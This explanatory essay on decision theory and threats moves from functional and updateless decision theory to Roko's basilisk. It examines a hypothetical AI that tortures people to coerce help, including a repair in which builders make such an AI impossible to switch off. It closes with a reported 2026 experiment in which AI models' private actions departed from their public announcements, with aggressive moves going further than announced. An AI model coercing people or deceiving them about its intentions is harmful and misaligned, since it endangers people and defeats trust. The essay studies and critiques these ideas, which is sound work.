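Kroon thinks they overlook emotion. When a nation's leaders imagine its destruction, after all they have done to show how much they care about preventing it, they feel angry and want revenge. While imagining this, they decide to retaliate if it happens, though they know that would be irrational. Both they and their enemy can see that they might really do it. The leaders can make retaliation more likely by keeping weapons ready and avoiding procedures that would delay a launch.

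Kroon argues that such people can still be fully rational. A glass is fragile even if it would not break in highly unusual circumstances, and a person can likewise be rational even if some disaster would make them act irrationally. If deterrence fails and they retaliate, they turn out to be less than fully rational, which Kroon regards as a kind of bad luck.

One objection is that people are poor judges of how they would behave in a crisis. Someone watching a violent film may feel sure he would fight back, but be wrong. Kroon accepts that this weakens some threats. An attack on an ally provokes less anger than an attack on one's own country, and he thinks this made it hard for the United States to convince others that it would retaliate for a nuclear attack on Western Europe.

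If Kroon is right, Kavka was wrong to think that only an irrational or corrupted agent could form the intention to retaliate. But Kroon still regards retaliation as irrational, and says that agents who stayed truly rational after an attack would not retaliate. His account also depends on an injury to the agent's deepest interests. A robber whose victim refuses to pay has not suffered such an injury, and a threatener that never feels anger could not form an intention in this way.

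### Acts, intentions and plans

Both sides can agree that intending to punish is worth 4.4 beforehand and that actually punishing after a refusal is worth −1. They disagree about which figure should guide the threatener's final decision.

Defenders of intentions and plans can point out that agents who consider only the effects of each act do worse, since they make no credible threats and get 0. Parfit replies that a theory of rationality is not wrong just because people can benefit from violating it. People can also benefit from reasoning badly, and nobody concludes that their reasoning is then good. This seems right. The 4.4 is a good reason to form the intention to carry out the threat, if the threatener can, but once the target has refused, the threatener can only choose whether to lose 1.

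Assessing whole plans would not by itself change that conclusion. In 1994 Gauthier assessed whole plans and still found it irrational to carry out a single failed threat, because he let the threatener take account of the refusal. To justify punishing, the threatener would have to judge its plan as if it did not yet know that the target had refused, as updateless decision theory recommends.

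## Does judging policies instead of acts justify punishment?

Around 2009, in online discussions about agents whose choices others can predict, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory and the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented a version for philosophers, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought it into an academic journal. On all these theories, an agent should consider how others would have treated it if it were the kind of agent that makes a given choice.

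### Why causal decision theory never punishes

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares its available acts by imagining performing each one while everything the act doesn't cause stays the same. Once the target in the demand game has refused, nothing the threatener does can change the refusal, so punishing only makes the threatener worse off. This is true even if the target predicted the threatener's choice perfectly.

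Evidential decision theory, the main rival among philosophers, recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had performed. A threatener that follows this theory doesn't punish either. It already knows that the target refused, so learning that it had punished would only mean learning that it had lost 1.

### Newcomb's problem

The newer theories start from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

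Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because nothing you do now can change what the predictor left, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. But people who reason like this usually find the opaque box empty. They get $11,000 on average, while people who take only the opaque box get $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, a working calculator elsewhere will show the same, although neither affects the other. A good predictor likewise works out what the agent's way of deciding will produce, so it is a mistake to imagine the agent taking both boxes while the prediction stays the same. Functional decision theory recommends asking which result of the agent's decision procedure would lead to the best outcome and acting on that result, which doesn't require believing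 that a choice can affect the past.

Under functional decision theory, a correlation alone is not a reason to change how one acts. Suppose a hidden condition caused both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself was harmless. The cancer would not depend on anyone's reasoning about whether to smoke, so the theory would give a smoker no reason to stop.

### Paying after the fact

Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to a threat, because the agent chooses after learning what the other party has done. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. If he follows causal or evidential decision theory, he knows in advance that he won't pay, so he can't honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave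 him behind.

If dying is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, he loses $10,990 on average with a policy of paying and $990,000 with a policy of not paying. Functional decision theory therefore recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone in his position would bind himself to pay if he could. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform it predictably without being bound. They also object to causal decision theory because its followers would want to replace it before meeting such a driver.

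But the hitchhiker has already got what he wanted, like Gauthier's farmer after the harvest. A threatener whose target has refused is more like someone who has lost a bet. Imagine a predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for 1. If it lands heads, she gives you 5, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth 2 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying loses you 1 and gains you nothing.

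Timeless and updateless decision theory give different answers about the coin toss. Timeless decision theory lets an agent take account of what it has learned. It recommends paying the driver, because the hitchhiker would not be in the city if he were someone who doesn't pay. But it recommends against paying after the coin lands tails, because payment can no longer achieve anything. Updateless decision theory recommends paying even then, because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the toss. Functional decision theory, in the form that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, also compares whole policies.

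A threatener that follows timeless decision theory may therefore lose its motive to punish when the target refuses, because it learns that its readiness to punish did not influence that target. An updateless threatener keeps its motive even after seeing the refusal.

### What a policy of punishing is worth

Suppose a share *c* of targets predict the threatener's policy correctly and respond to it. They comply if it punishes refusals and refuse if it does not. All other targets refuse whatever the policy is. On average, a policy of punishing every refusal is worth

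5*c* − (1 − *c*) = 6*c* − 1.

This is the same formula as for a threatener that binds itself in advance, so punishing is the better policy when *c* is greater than 1/6. Targets who would comply anyway don't affect the comparison, since the threatener gets 5 from them under either policy.

This threatener has not bound itself, so it can let a refusal pass. When a target refuses despite the threat, the threatener still chooses a payoff of −1 over 0.

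Gauthier's 1984 theory had a similar result, which he gave up because a threatener learns from a refusal that its threat was a mistake. A threatener following updateless decision theory would disregard that lesson and carry out even the threats Gauthier called apocalyptic, as long as enough targets respond to its policy.

A threatener that judges policies instead of acts still uses what it observes, because a policy can prescribe different acts in different situations. Suppose that out of 100 targets, 60 respond to the policy and 40 refuse regardless, 30 of them because the demand never reached them. If the threatener punishes every refusal, it gains 300 from the 60 who comply and loses 40 by punishing the rest, for a net 260. If it can recognise the 30 and spare them, it nets 290, provided that no other target can convincingly pretend the demand never reached it. The theory therefore gives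 no reason to punish a target whose choice plainly could not have depended on the policy.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified version of functional decision theory, raises a further complication about predictors that simulate the agent. If an agent in Newcomb's problem could tell whether it was being simulated, its best policy would be to take one box when simulated and both when real. By the same reasoning, a threatener that could tell the difference would punish simulated refusals but not real ones. A target that suspected this would have no reason to comply, so the argument for punishing needs a target that can predict what the threatener will do when the refusal is real.

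### The target can have a policy too

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to the victim of a threat. In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that, once started, can't be stopped and will publish the information unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment.

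A victim who follows causal decision theory would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter, so the blackmailer never sends it.

The theory can recommend refusing even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. According to the theory, even the rare victim who has received a letter by mistake should then refuse and lose $1,000,000. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, and the theory would recommend paying.

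The demand game works the same way. Suppose a share *d* of threateners predict the target's policy and threaten only targets that would comply, while the rest threaten everyone and punish every refusal. A target that always complies loses 3, while one that always refuses loses nothing to the threateners who predict its policy and 6 to the others, or 6(1 − *d*) on average. Refusing is the better policy when *d* is above 1/2. If every threatener predicts the target's policy, a target that always refuses loses nothing instead of 3.

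Under the same theory, then, punishing is the threatener's best policy if targets adapt to the threatener, and refusing is the target's best policy if threateners adapt to the target. If two updateless agents meet and each expects the other to adapt, the target refuses, the threatener punishes, and they get −1 and −6. Commitment races end the same way, but here neither side has had to bind itself.

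Backward induction gave a single outcome in the original demand game because the threatener moved last. Agents that choose whole policies in effect choose at the same time, so updateless decision theory allows both the Nash equilibrium in which the threat works and the one in which the target refuses and goes unpunished.

In the blackmail example, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer bases her decision on what she expects the victim to do. If she would start the program regardless, and the victim knew this, their theory would recommend paying. To apply the theory, an agent needs a map of everything that depends on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares take this map as given and describe constructing one as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In a dispute over a threat, the map has to show who adapts to whom, which is what the two sides are fighting over.

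Functional decision theory was developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggested that the theory may really be a way to specify games with good predictors, which game theorists could then solve by their usual methods. On that reading, the theory would help describe the demand game but would not settle which of its two equilibria to choose.

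A threatener might try to force the target to adapt by making itself as unresponsive as a rock. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* objects that an agent that does this for one encounter and collects the proceeds afterwards is still an agent. This is a good reason for targets to look for whoever stands to gain, but a policy of refusing deters that agent only if it foresaw the policy before making itself unresponsive.

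### Blackmail or fair trade?

Supporters of these theories often say that agents following them would refuse blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides. In the online discussion *I ignore all threats of blackmail*, one participant considers an AI that is torturing people and offers to stop in return for something. On this participant's view, you should refuse if the AI started the torture to extract a concession, but accept if it started because it enjoys torturing people, since the deal then benefits both sides. The discussion also raises the awkward case of an AI that started the torture as blackmail because it wrongly expected you to give in.

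The difference lies in what the other party would have done if they had expected a refusal. This also explains why functional decision theory recommends paying the driver in the desert but not the blackmailer with the program. If they expected no payment, the driver would leave the hitchhiker to die, but the blackmailer would leave her victim alone.

But suppose the driver would rather rescue the hitchhiker for nothing than let him die. A policy of never paying would then get him a free ride, and her demand for $1,000 begins to look like extortion. If she resolves to leave behind anyone who won't pay, the same demand becomes a trade again. This way of telling threats from trades therefore favours whoever is more stubborn.

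Another way to identify a threat is to ask what the other party would do if it had no hope of influencing you. By this standard, the punishment in the demand game is a threat, because the threatener would not otherwise choose to lose 1. But a responder in the ultimatum game who rejects anything below half is also making a threat, since for someone who cares only about money, rejecting an offer makes sense only if the prospect of rejection influences proposers. Even a policy of ignoring threats counts as a threat, since the target accepts a loss of 6 instead of 3 to influence threateners.

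Judging whether a demand is fair requires a baseline of fair conduct, which decision theory does not supply. Most people would say that a responder who insists on half is defending a fair share and that a proposer who insists on 80 is asking for too much, but that judgment relies on such a baseline. If the target in the demand game had earlier taken something from the threatener, the threatener might regard its demand as a claim for repayment, while the target might count only from the present and regard it as extortion. Both could sincerely follow a rule of resisting threats and accepting fair trades and still end up with −1 and −6.

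### Is it rational to choose a known loss?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers a blackmailer who could ruin you, asks for only $1, and will never trouble you again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely approach people who refuse. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because the blackmailer has already approached you and you cannot change that.

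Schwarz also questions whether followers of the theory do better. Among people who already face the blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers come out ahead only if one also counts how rarely anyone blackmails them. One of his readers replied that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a refuser, so Schwarz's comparison involved an impossible case. Schwarz answered that the predictors in his examples can make mistakes. He would compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

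The choice of test matters just as much for threateners. When their targets have refused, threateners who punish do worse than those who don't. But among all threateners, those with a policy of punishing do better if *c* is above 1/6.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) makes a similar objection with a more extreme case. You are the last person in the universe, facing two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. According to a note from a long-dead predictor, she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion times.

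Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death. People with that policy almost always find the left box empty and save $100, and the tiny risk of death would outweigh that saving only for someone who valued their life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks every decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most. Punishing a refusal in the demand game violates this principle.

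Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, replied that the theory has a clear standard of success, under which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value according to the agent's initial beliefs. In his view, a decision problem should include how agents come to face it. Since the predictor in MacAskill's case is nearly always right, one should judge a policy by all the situations she might create, not only the one with the bomb.

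*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the case to ransomware. Criminals prefer to attack companies that will pay, so a company that never pays is usually safe, but occasionally a criminal misjudges it and the company suffers a large loss. The essay concludes that critics are judging the outcome in one situation while defenders are judging the policy, and that calling a choice "rational" does not settle who is right.

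This describes the disagreement well, but it leaves the threatener without a reason to punish. Everyone in the debate can agree that the threatener would have wanted a policy of punishing. Demski's standard gives it a reason to follow that policy after a refusal only if it should keep acting on beliefs it now knows are out of date. The usual defence is that agents who do so get more on average, but as Parfit said of Gauthier's theory, a way of thinking can be useful without being correct.

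Schwarz and MacAskill can both explain why it is good to be an agent that resists blackmail. Schwarz would give the agent enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, which is the same solution as giving a threatener a desire for revenge. MacAskill would apply causal decision theory to dispositions as well as acts. It could then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, or who punishes refusals, even though refusing or punishing would be wrong when the time came.

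### Whose predictions count?

The calculation with *c* counts only targets whose predictions depend on the threatener's policy. MacAskill argues that most predictions don't depend on the predicted agent's policy. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tended to take two, a predictor could beat chance by asking where people came from. Under functional decision theory, this is a mere correlation, so one should take both boxes. Similarly, a target may expect punishment only because similar threateners have usually punished. It would comply whatever this threatener had decided, so its compliance doesn't support a policy of punishing.

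MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems follow the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign calculator's sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative".

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that one can translate between the calculators by adding or removing the sign, and that an agent needs only such a translation. The agent it describes starts with the choice causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for evidence that some process elsewhere matches its own decision-making, and changes its choice only if the change is still worthwhile given the chance that the match isn't real. In the demand game, a threatener would adopt a policy of punishing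 only if it put the chance of such a match above 1/6. It could seldom justify an estimate that high for a stranger who knew little about how it makes decisions.

Schwarz raises the deeper difficulty that functional decision theory requires agents to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different result from the one it actually gives. That is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but note that mathematicians comfortably reason from unproved statements that may turn out to be false.

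The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), considers the theory too underspecified to give real recommendations. He also points out that its followers would do badly under a government that tortured them for their beliefs. Its defenders answer that anyone can invent a hostile world for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends this restriction, arguing that critics would never hold other ways of making decisions to the standard they apply to this theory.

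Demski thinks updateless decision theory avoids many of these difficulties when only one agent is choosing, because it can compare policies without supposing anything impossible. He acknowledges that this does not cover games with more than one player, and a threat always involves at least two.

### A theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests a way out of the stalemate. (LessWrong is an online forum where many of these ideas developed.) It treats updateless reasoning as a theory of how to commit oneself and leaves open whether the resulting acts are rational. An agent would resolve, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, and would keep that resolution even when facing MacAskill's bomb, out of something like loyalty to its past self. Its author prefers the original theories, but argues that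 this version gives the same practical advice without claiming that burning to death is rational.

The earlier arguments about commitment also apply to this proposal. A threatener that cannot abandon its resolution will punish, like any threatener that has bound itself. If it can still abandon the resolution, it is in the position of someone who has won Kavka's million but not yet drunk the toxin, except that its plan has gained it nothing.

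## Would a future AI punish people who did not help create it?

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a powerful and well-meaning future AI would punish people who knew it might one day exist but did not do enough to help create it. Roko Mijic posted it on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, using ideas from timeless decision theory. The name refers to a legendary serpent that kills with a glance, because Roko suspected that people who had thought about the argument would be the most likely to be punished.

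A future AI does not exist when people decide whether to help create it, so it cannot announce a threat, commit itself beforehand to carrying one out, or let anyone inspect its code. Its threat could affect their decision only through what they can work out about it in advance.

### Roko's argument

Roko had in mind a design that Yudkowsky had proposed, called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Set out in order, the argument is:

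1. People may one day build an extremely powerful AI that wants to do as much good as it can.
2. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it might have saved many of them.
3. People alive now can make its creation likelier, for example by giving money to reduce the risk that some catastrophe destroys humanity first.
4. Some of these people can predict how the AI will treat those who knew all this and held back.
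5. If they predict punishment, they will give more.
6. They will predict punishment only if the AI really would punish, so the AI has a reason to do so.
7. Therefore, once it exists, the AI will punish people who knew about the risks and gave less than they could.

Roko raised this possibility as an objection to building such an AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* recounts that one commenter told him threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the institute now called MIRI, which hoped to develop a safe AI. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute to choose a design that could not threaten people who were working to reduce the risks.

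Popular versions often leave this out. In 2018, for instance, The Conversation presented the argument as a dilemma in which people either help the AI and become obsolete or refuse and risk eternal punishment. It compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is so great.

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic for about five years. He later explained that he thought Roko was wrong but feared that another version of the argument might work. Outsiders often took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument, although commenters there had promptly rejected it. In a 2016 survey of the forum's wider community, 72 per cent of the 1,469 people who answered a question about the argument called it incorrect, 23 per cent called it correct but thought its conclusions did not apply for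 other reasons, and 5 per cent simply called it correct.

### What would the punishment achieve?

By the time the AI can punish anyone, people have either helped or not. Punishing those who didn't help would use up resources, and it could not bring the AI's creation forward or save anyone who died before it existed. In a 2014 comment, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument.

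A well-meaning AI would have more reason not to punish people than a selfish one. Roko's AI is supposed to care about people, so it would count the suffering it inflicted as a loss.

Many of the people the AI might want to punish would also be dead. *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account on the website RationalWiki, describes a version in which the AI would punish a simulation of the person instead. The AI would have to reconstruct that person from records, most of which no longer exist. The threat would also have to influence people who know that only a copy will suffer. Some LessWrong users think that a sufficiently exact copy of you would be you. Someone who disagrees has less reason to fear the threat, though they may pity the copy.

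*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* considers a variant in which you may already be one of the simulations. If a future AI has created many people who think very much like you, then your inclination to dismiss the argument might be a sign that you are one of those it will punish. The essay then raises a doubt about this reasoning, because there is exactly one observer who is you whether or not the AI has created the others.

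The variant also doesn't solve the original problem. A simulated person can't help to create an AI that is already running the simulation. The AI could gain only if the fear of being simulated had made the original people help. But they have already acted by the time the AI decides whether to run any simulations, so the simulations would be as useless as any other punishment.

### A demand that nobody made

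An AI that does not yet exist has not committed itself to anything, although Roko wrote that the future AI "may have precommitted" to punish. By the time it could commit, the people it wanted to influence would already have made their choices. Schelling's point about targets who act before anyone threatens them therefore applies to every target here.

The AI also hasn't told anyone what it wants. Roko had to guess, and his post contains several versions of the demand. In one, the AI punishes everyone who knew about the risks and gave less than all their disposable income. In another, it punishes perhaps the least generous half of donors. Under that rule, it would punish half the donors however much they all gave.

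Roko also suggested that someone might satisfy the AI by buying a lottery ticket with the firm intention of donating any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so the buyer would win and donate in some branch. A present-day threatener could say whether it accepted the ticket, but people trying to satisfy a future AI would have to guess whether it demanded everything they had or only the price of a ticket.

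### Who could predict the AI?

With the demand game's payoffs, an agent that follows updateless decision theory values a policy of punishing at 5*c* − (1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of targets who correctly predict the policy and respond to it.

Suppose 1,000 people knew about the AI and one of them could predict it in this way. The AI would gain 5 from that person and lose 999 by punishing the others, for a net loss of 994. If nobody could predict it, the AI would lose 1,000. Without a policy of punishing, it would lose nothing.

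The payoffs could be different, since a very powerful AI might lose little by punishing people and find early help extremely valuable. If each person's help were worth 5,000 instead of 5, one predictor in 1,000 would be enough to give the policy a net value of 4,001. A small *c* therefore does not by itself make the policy a bad one. But if *c* is zero, no amount of potential help can make the policy worthwhile, because nobody's help depends on it.

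There are good reasons to think *c* is zero or negligible. Someone who donates because Roko's post frightened them would have done so even if the AI were never going to hurt anyone, so they don't count towards *c*.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2014. He argued that an AI that could influence people this way would much prefer to have them believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out. He compared this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would like the other to expect cooperation and then be free to defect. A player can rule that out only with very strong knowledge of how the other decides. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough about a future AI to give it a reason to punish them, even if they tried.

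*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a "retro blackmail" problem in which a human researcher has access to a wealthy AI's original source code. The researcher can release a harmful computer virus and demand payment from the AI, but does so only after becoming confident that the AI would pay. The researcher can work out what this AI would do from its code, but nobody can read the code of an AI that does not exist yet.

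To count towards *c*, a person would need to know whether the AI they were dealing with would punish people. Knowing its general preferences may not be enough. A beginner who could never predict a chess program's next move can still predict that it would rather lose a pawn than its queen. In the same way, people might reasonably expect almost any future AI to prefer a world in which it exists. But an AI that punishes and an AI that doesn't could both prefer such a world, so knowing about this preference doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

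A future AI could probably tell how little people in 2010 knew about it, so even an updateless AI would have reason not to punish any of them.

### Other possible AIs

Extreme punishments can make even unlikely threats seem worth obeying. Suppose helping lowers a person's payoff by 3, as complying does in the demand game, but the punishment lowers it by 6,000 instead of 6. The critical risk then falls from 1/2 to 1/2,000. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and he put the probability of harm at something like 1 in 500. Because that is higher than 1/2,000, helping looks prudent.

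This calculation considers only one possible AI. Another might punish people for helping the first, perhaps because the two have opposed aims and only one of them can come to exist. A third might punish anyone who gives in to threats, to discourage others from making them. If *a* is the chance of punishment for not helping and *b* is the chance of punishment for helping, a person does better by helping only if

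6,000 × (*a* − *b*) > 3,

which means that *a* must exceed *b* by more than 1/2,000, or 0.05 percentage points. With *a* at 0.2 per cent, helping stops being worthwhile once *b* reaches 0.15 per cent. Making the punishment more severe does not help when *a* and *b* are equal, because the two dangers still cancel out.

The same objection applies to Pascal's wager, since a different god might punish people who believed for the sake of the reward. Someone who fears the basilisk can answer that the cases differ because people are actually trying to build powerful AI, and an AI that wants to exist seems more likely than one that punishes those who helped it. They can add that Roko's version is the best known, so it may be the one most people would expect.

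The first part of this answer is fair, but it leaves open which AI to help. If every possible AI wants to exist, making one more likely makes its rivals less likely, and the rivals would have as much reason to punish people as it would. If only one AI is possible and it is sure to appear, help can at most change when it appears. A thought experiment's fame today has little influence on which AI people end up building.

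It is hard to show that *a* and *b* are exactly equal, and if the punishment is severe enough, even a tiny difference would matter. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt any particular demand than to conclude that all the risks cancel out. More basically, an AI would gain nothing by punishing people who could not predict it, which is a reason to think that *a* and *b* are both extremely small.

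Possible AIs might also compete for help by promising rewards. People would presumably rather help an AI that offered a large reward for a small donation than one that threatened them with torture. But these promises are as hard to believe as the hitchhiker's, because the AI would already have the help by the time it could give the reward.

### Would a well-meaning AI use torture?

Roko recognised that the punishment would be unjust, but called it an "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare. If the fear of punishment brought the AI into existence one day sooner and this saved 150,000 lives, a strict utilitarian might accept the torture of a few thousand people to achieve this.

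Yudkowsky said there was about zero probability that a well-designed AI would torture people for not helping it. He said that if he had expected a particular design to do this, he would have built a different AI. Coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to reflect human values as a whole, and most people object strongly to torture even when shown a calculation in its favour.

This makes the punishment unlikely but doesn't quite rule it out, since well-meaning governments punish people too. They can defend punishment only if it prevents something worse, though. An AI that shared Roko's utilitarian outlook would have to justify its policy by the lives it had saved, and the policy would have saved none if nobody had been able to predict it.

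The threat might reduce the help the AI receives. The basilisk punishes only people who knew about the risks, so everyone else is safest if they never learn about them. Roko noted that the future might be pleasant for people who ignored the problem and terrible for many of those who tried to solve it. An AI that wanted more help would have little reason to threaten its most likely supporters and spare everyone else.

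Unlike the target in the demand game, those supporters can also stop the threatener from ever existing. They can fund a different design or campaign against this one, as Roko did. Someone who believed in the basilisk would have a strong reason to do so, and the people best able to predict the AI are likely to include those deciding how to build it.

### Refusing to respond

In his angry reply to Roko in 2010, Yudkowsky said that the obvious solution was to accept every mutually beneficial trade with distant agents and ignore all their attempts at blackmail. He admitted that nobody had proved this formally.

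A policy of refusing works only if the threatener takes it into account. Here the order of events favours the target, because people choose first and the AI can see whether they ignored the supposed threat before it commits itself to anything. Those people could not observe the AI, so if either side adapts to the other, it must be the AI. Its best response to people who have already refused is to leave them alone. Similarly, in the retro blackmail problem, the researcher never releases the virus if the source code shows that the AI would not pay.

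A policy of not giving in to threats also defeated a real one, which a LessWrong user made in response to the ban on discussing the basilisk. The user announced that every time the site censored a post, they would slightly increase the risk of a global catastrophe by emailing right-wing bloggers, in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a commenter asked why the user would try to blackmail someone who would very likely not respond. Yudkowsky did not give in, even though this threatener, unlike the basilisk, existed, had stated a clear demand and had publicly promised to carry out the threat.

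Some people find it hard to stop worrying. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who fears the basilisk or something like it. Others used to explain why there was no need to worry, but the new user would often reply with a special case the explanation had not covered. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* is addressed to readers who have thought about the argument so long that they are no longer sure they can safely ignore it.

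A person can spend months imagining a future AI and still not know what the AI would need them to know, which is whether it would really punish people or only prefer them to think so. A person also doesn't have to resolve perfectly never to give in, because the AI's later conduct cannot change the choice of someone who worried, wavered and finally did nothing.

### Can the argument be repaired?

One way to repair the argument is to suppose that the AI values revenge. It would then value hurting people who had not helped for its own sake, and would need no theory about policies to justify doing so. Such an AI is possible, but it isn't the well-meaning AI that Roko described. We also have no particular reason to expect it to resent people who failed to help. It might equally resent its creators for how they had treated it, or for having created it at all. Unless people can find out whom it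 would resent, they can't protect themselves by helping.

A second repair supposes that people deliberately build an AI to punish anyone who doesn't contribute. This drops the assumption that nobody made a commitment in time. The builders exist now, so they can announce their demand, publish the code and try to make the system impossible to switch off. This would be an ordinary threat made by living people and enforced by a machine, much as Perimeter was meant to enforce a Soviet threat.

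Such builders would depend on the people they were threatening. Suppose 100 people could contribute and the project needs at least 60 of them. Each contributor loses 3, and if the project succeeds, everyone who refused loses 6. A person does better to contribute if the other 99 do, but would lose 3 and achieve nothing if nobody else did. Everyone contributing and nobody contributing are therefore both equilibria, but all 100 people prefer the second, in which nobody loses anything. They can also talk to one another, warn the authorities and support a safer project. Once the project succeeded, the builders would have the AI they wanted and would gain nothing from the punishment, so they would need to have made the punishment irreversible beforehand.

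People could attempt what this repair describes, and that would be a good reason to stop them. The repair does not show that a well-meaning AI would decide on its own to punish people, or that anyone should support an AI project when no such threat exists.

In a third version, the AI punishes people who didn't help create it so that others will cooperate with it later. This version drops the assumption that punishment couldn't improve the AI's future dealings. Like the monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model, an AI that needed cooperation from people or other AIs might make an example of those who hadn't helped.

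But they would make a poor example. They never received a demand, so punishing them would show later targets that the AI hurts people who had no clear way to avoid it, which gives those targets little reason to obey. The AI could deter refusal better by stating a new demand and punishing the first person who refused. If it were as powerful as Roko imagined, it might not need a reputation, since it could take what it wanted. If it were weak enough to depend on others, torturing people over an old grievance might unite those others against it.

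Even if punishing people improved its reputation, the AI would choose whom to punish based on the effect on that later audience. It might gain more by punishing a recent opponent, or by showing mercy to everyone who had ignored it before it existed. People today cannot know which it would do, so the possibility gives them no reason to obey a demand the AI has never made.

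## Do present AI agents carry out their threats, and can the damage be limited?

Researchers can observe what present AI agents do after making a demand, which they can't do with an imagined future AI. Most of these agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can choose actions in a situation described by a prompt. To test whether an agent carries out failed threats, an experimenter would let it threaten a punishment, have the target refuse, and then let the agent punish the target even though doing so would lower its own payoff, with no later rounds. The closest experiments each leave out part of this sequence, and the developers of most of the models tested have since released newer ones.

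### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models make the threats themselves, whereas the survey experiments on automated nuclear threats had people judge what a machine would do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side publicly announced what it intended to do and could add a conditional threat. It then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

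GPT-5.2's actions were close to its announcements 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When the models departed from their announcements, GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had said, Claude more often did more, and Gemini did each about equally often.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the actions were minor, but 60 per cent of its most aggressive actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later. We can't tell from these figures how often Claude's gravest threats were empty, because the turns are grouped by what Claude did. If Claude threatened a nuclear strike and then did something mild, the turn would count among the minor actions.

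The threats seldom worked. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", of which GPT-5.2 made 241. The opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 27 per cent of them, and held steady or escalated after the other 73 per cent. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the 73 per cent includes opponents that carried on as before. Payne also doesn't compare these turns with turns on which nobody made a threat, so some of the opponents that became less aggressive might have done so anyway.

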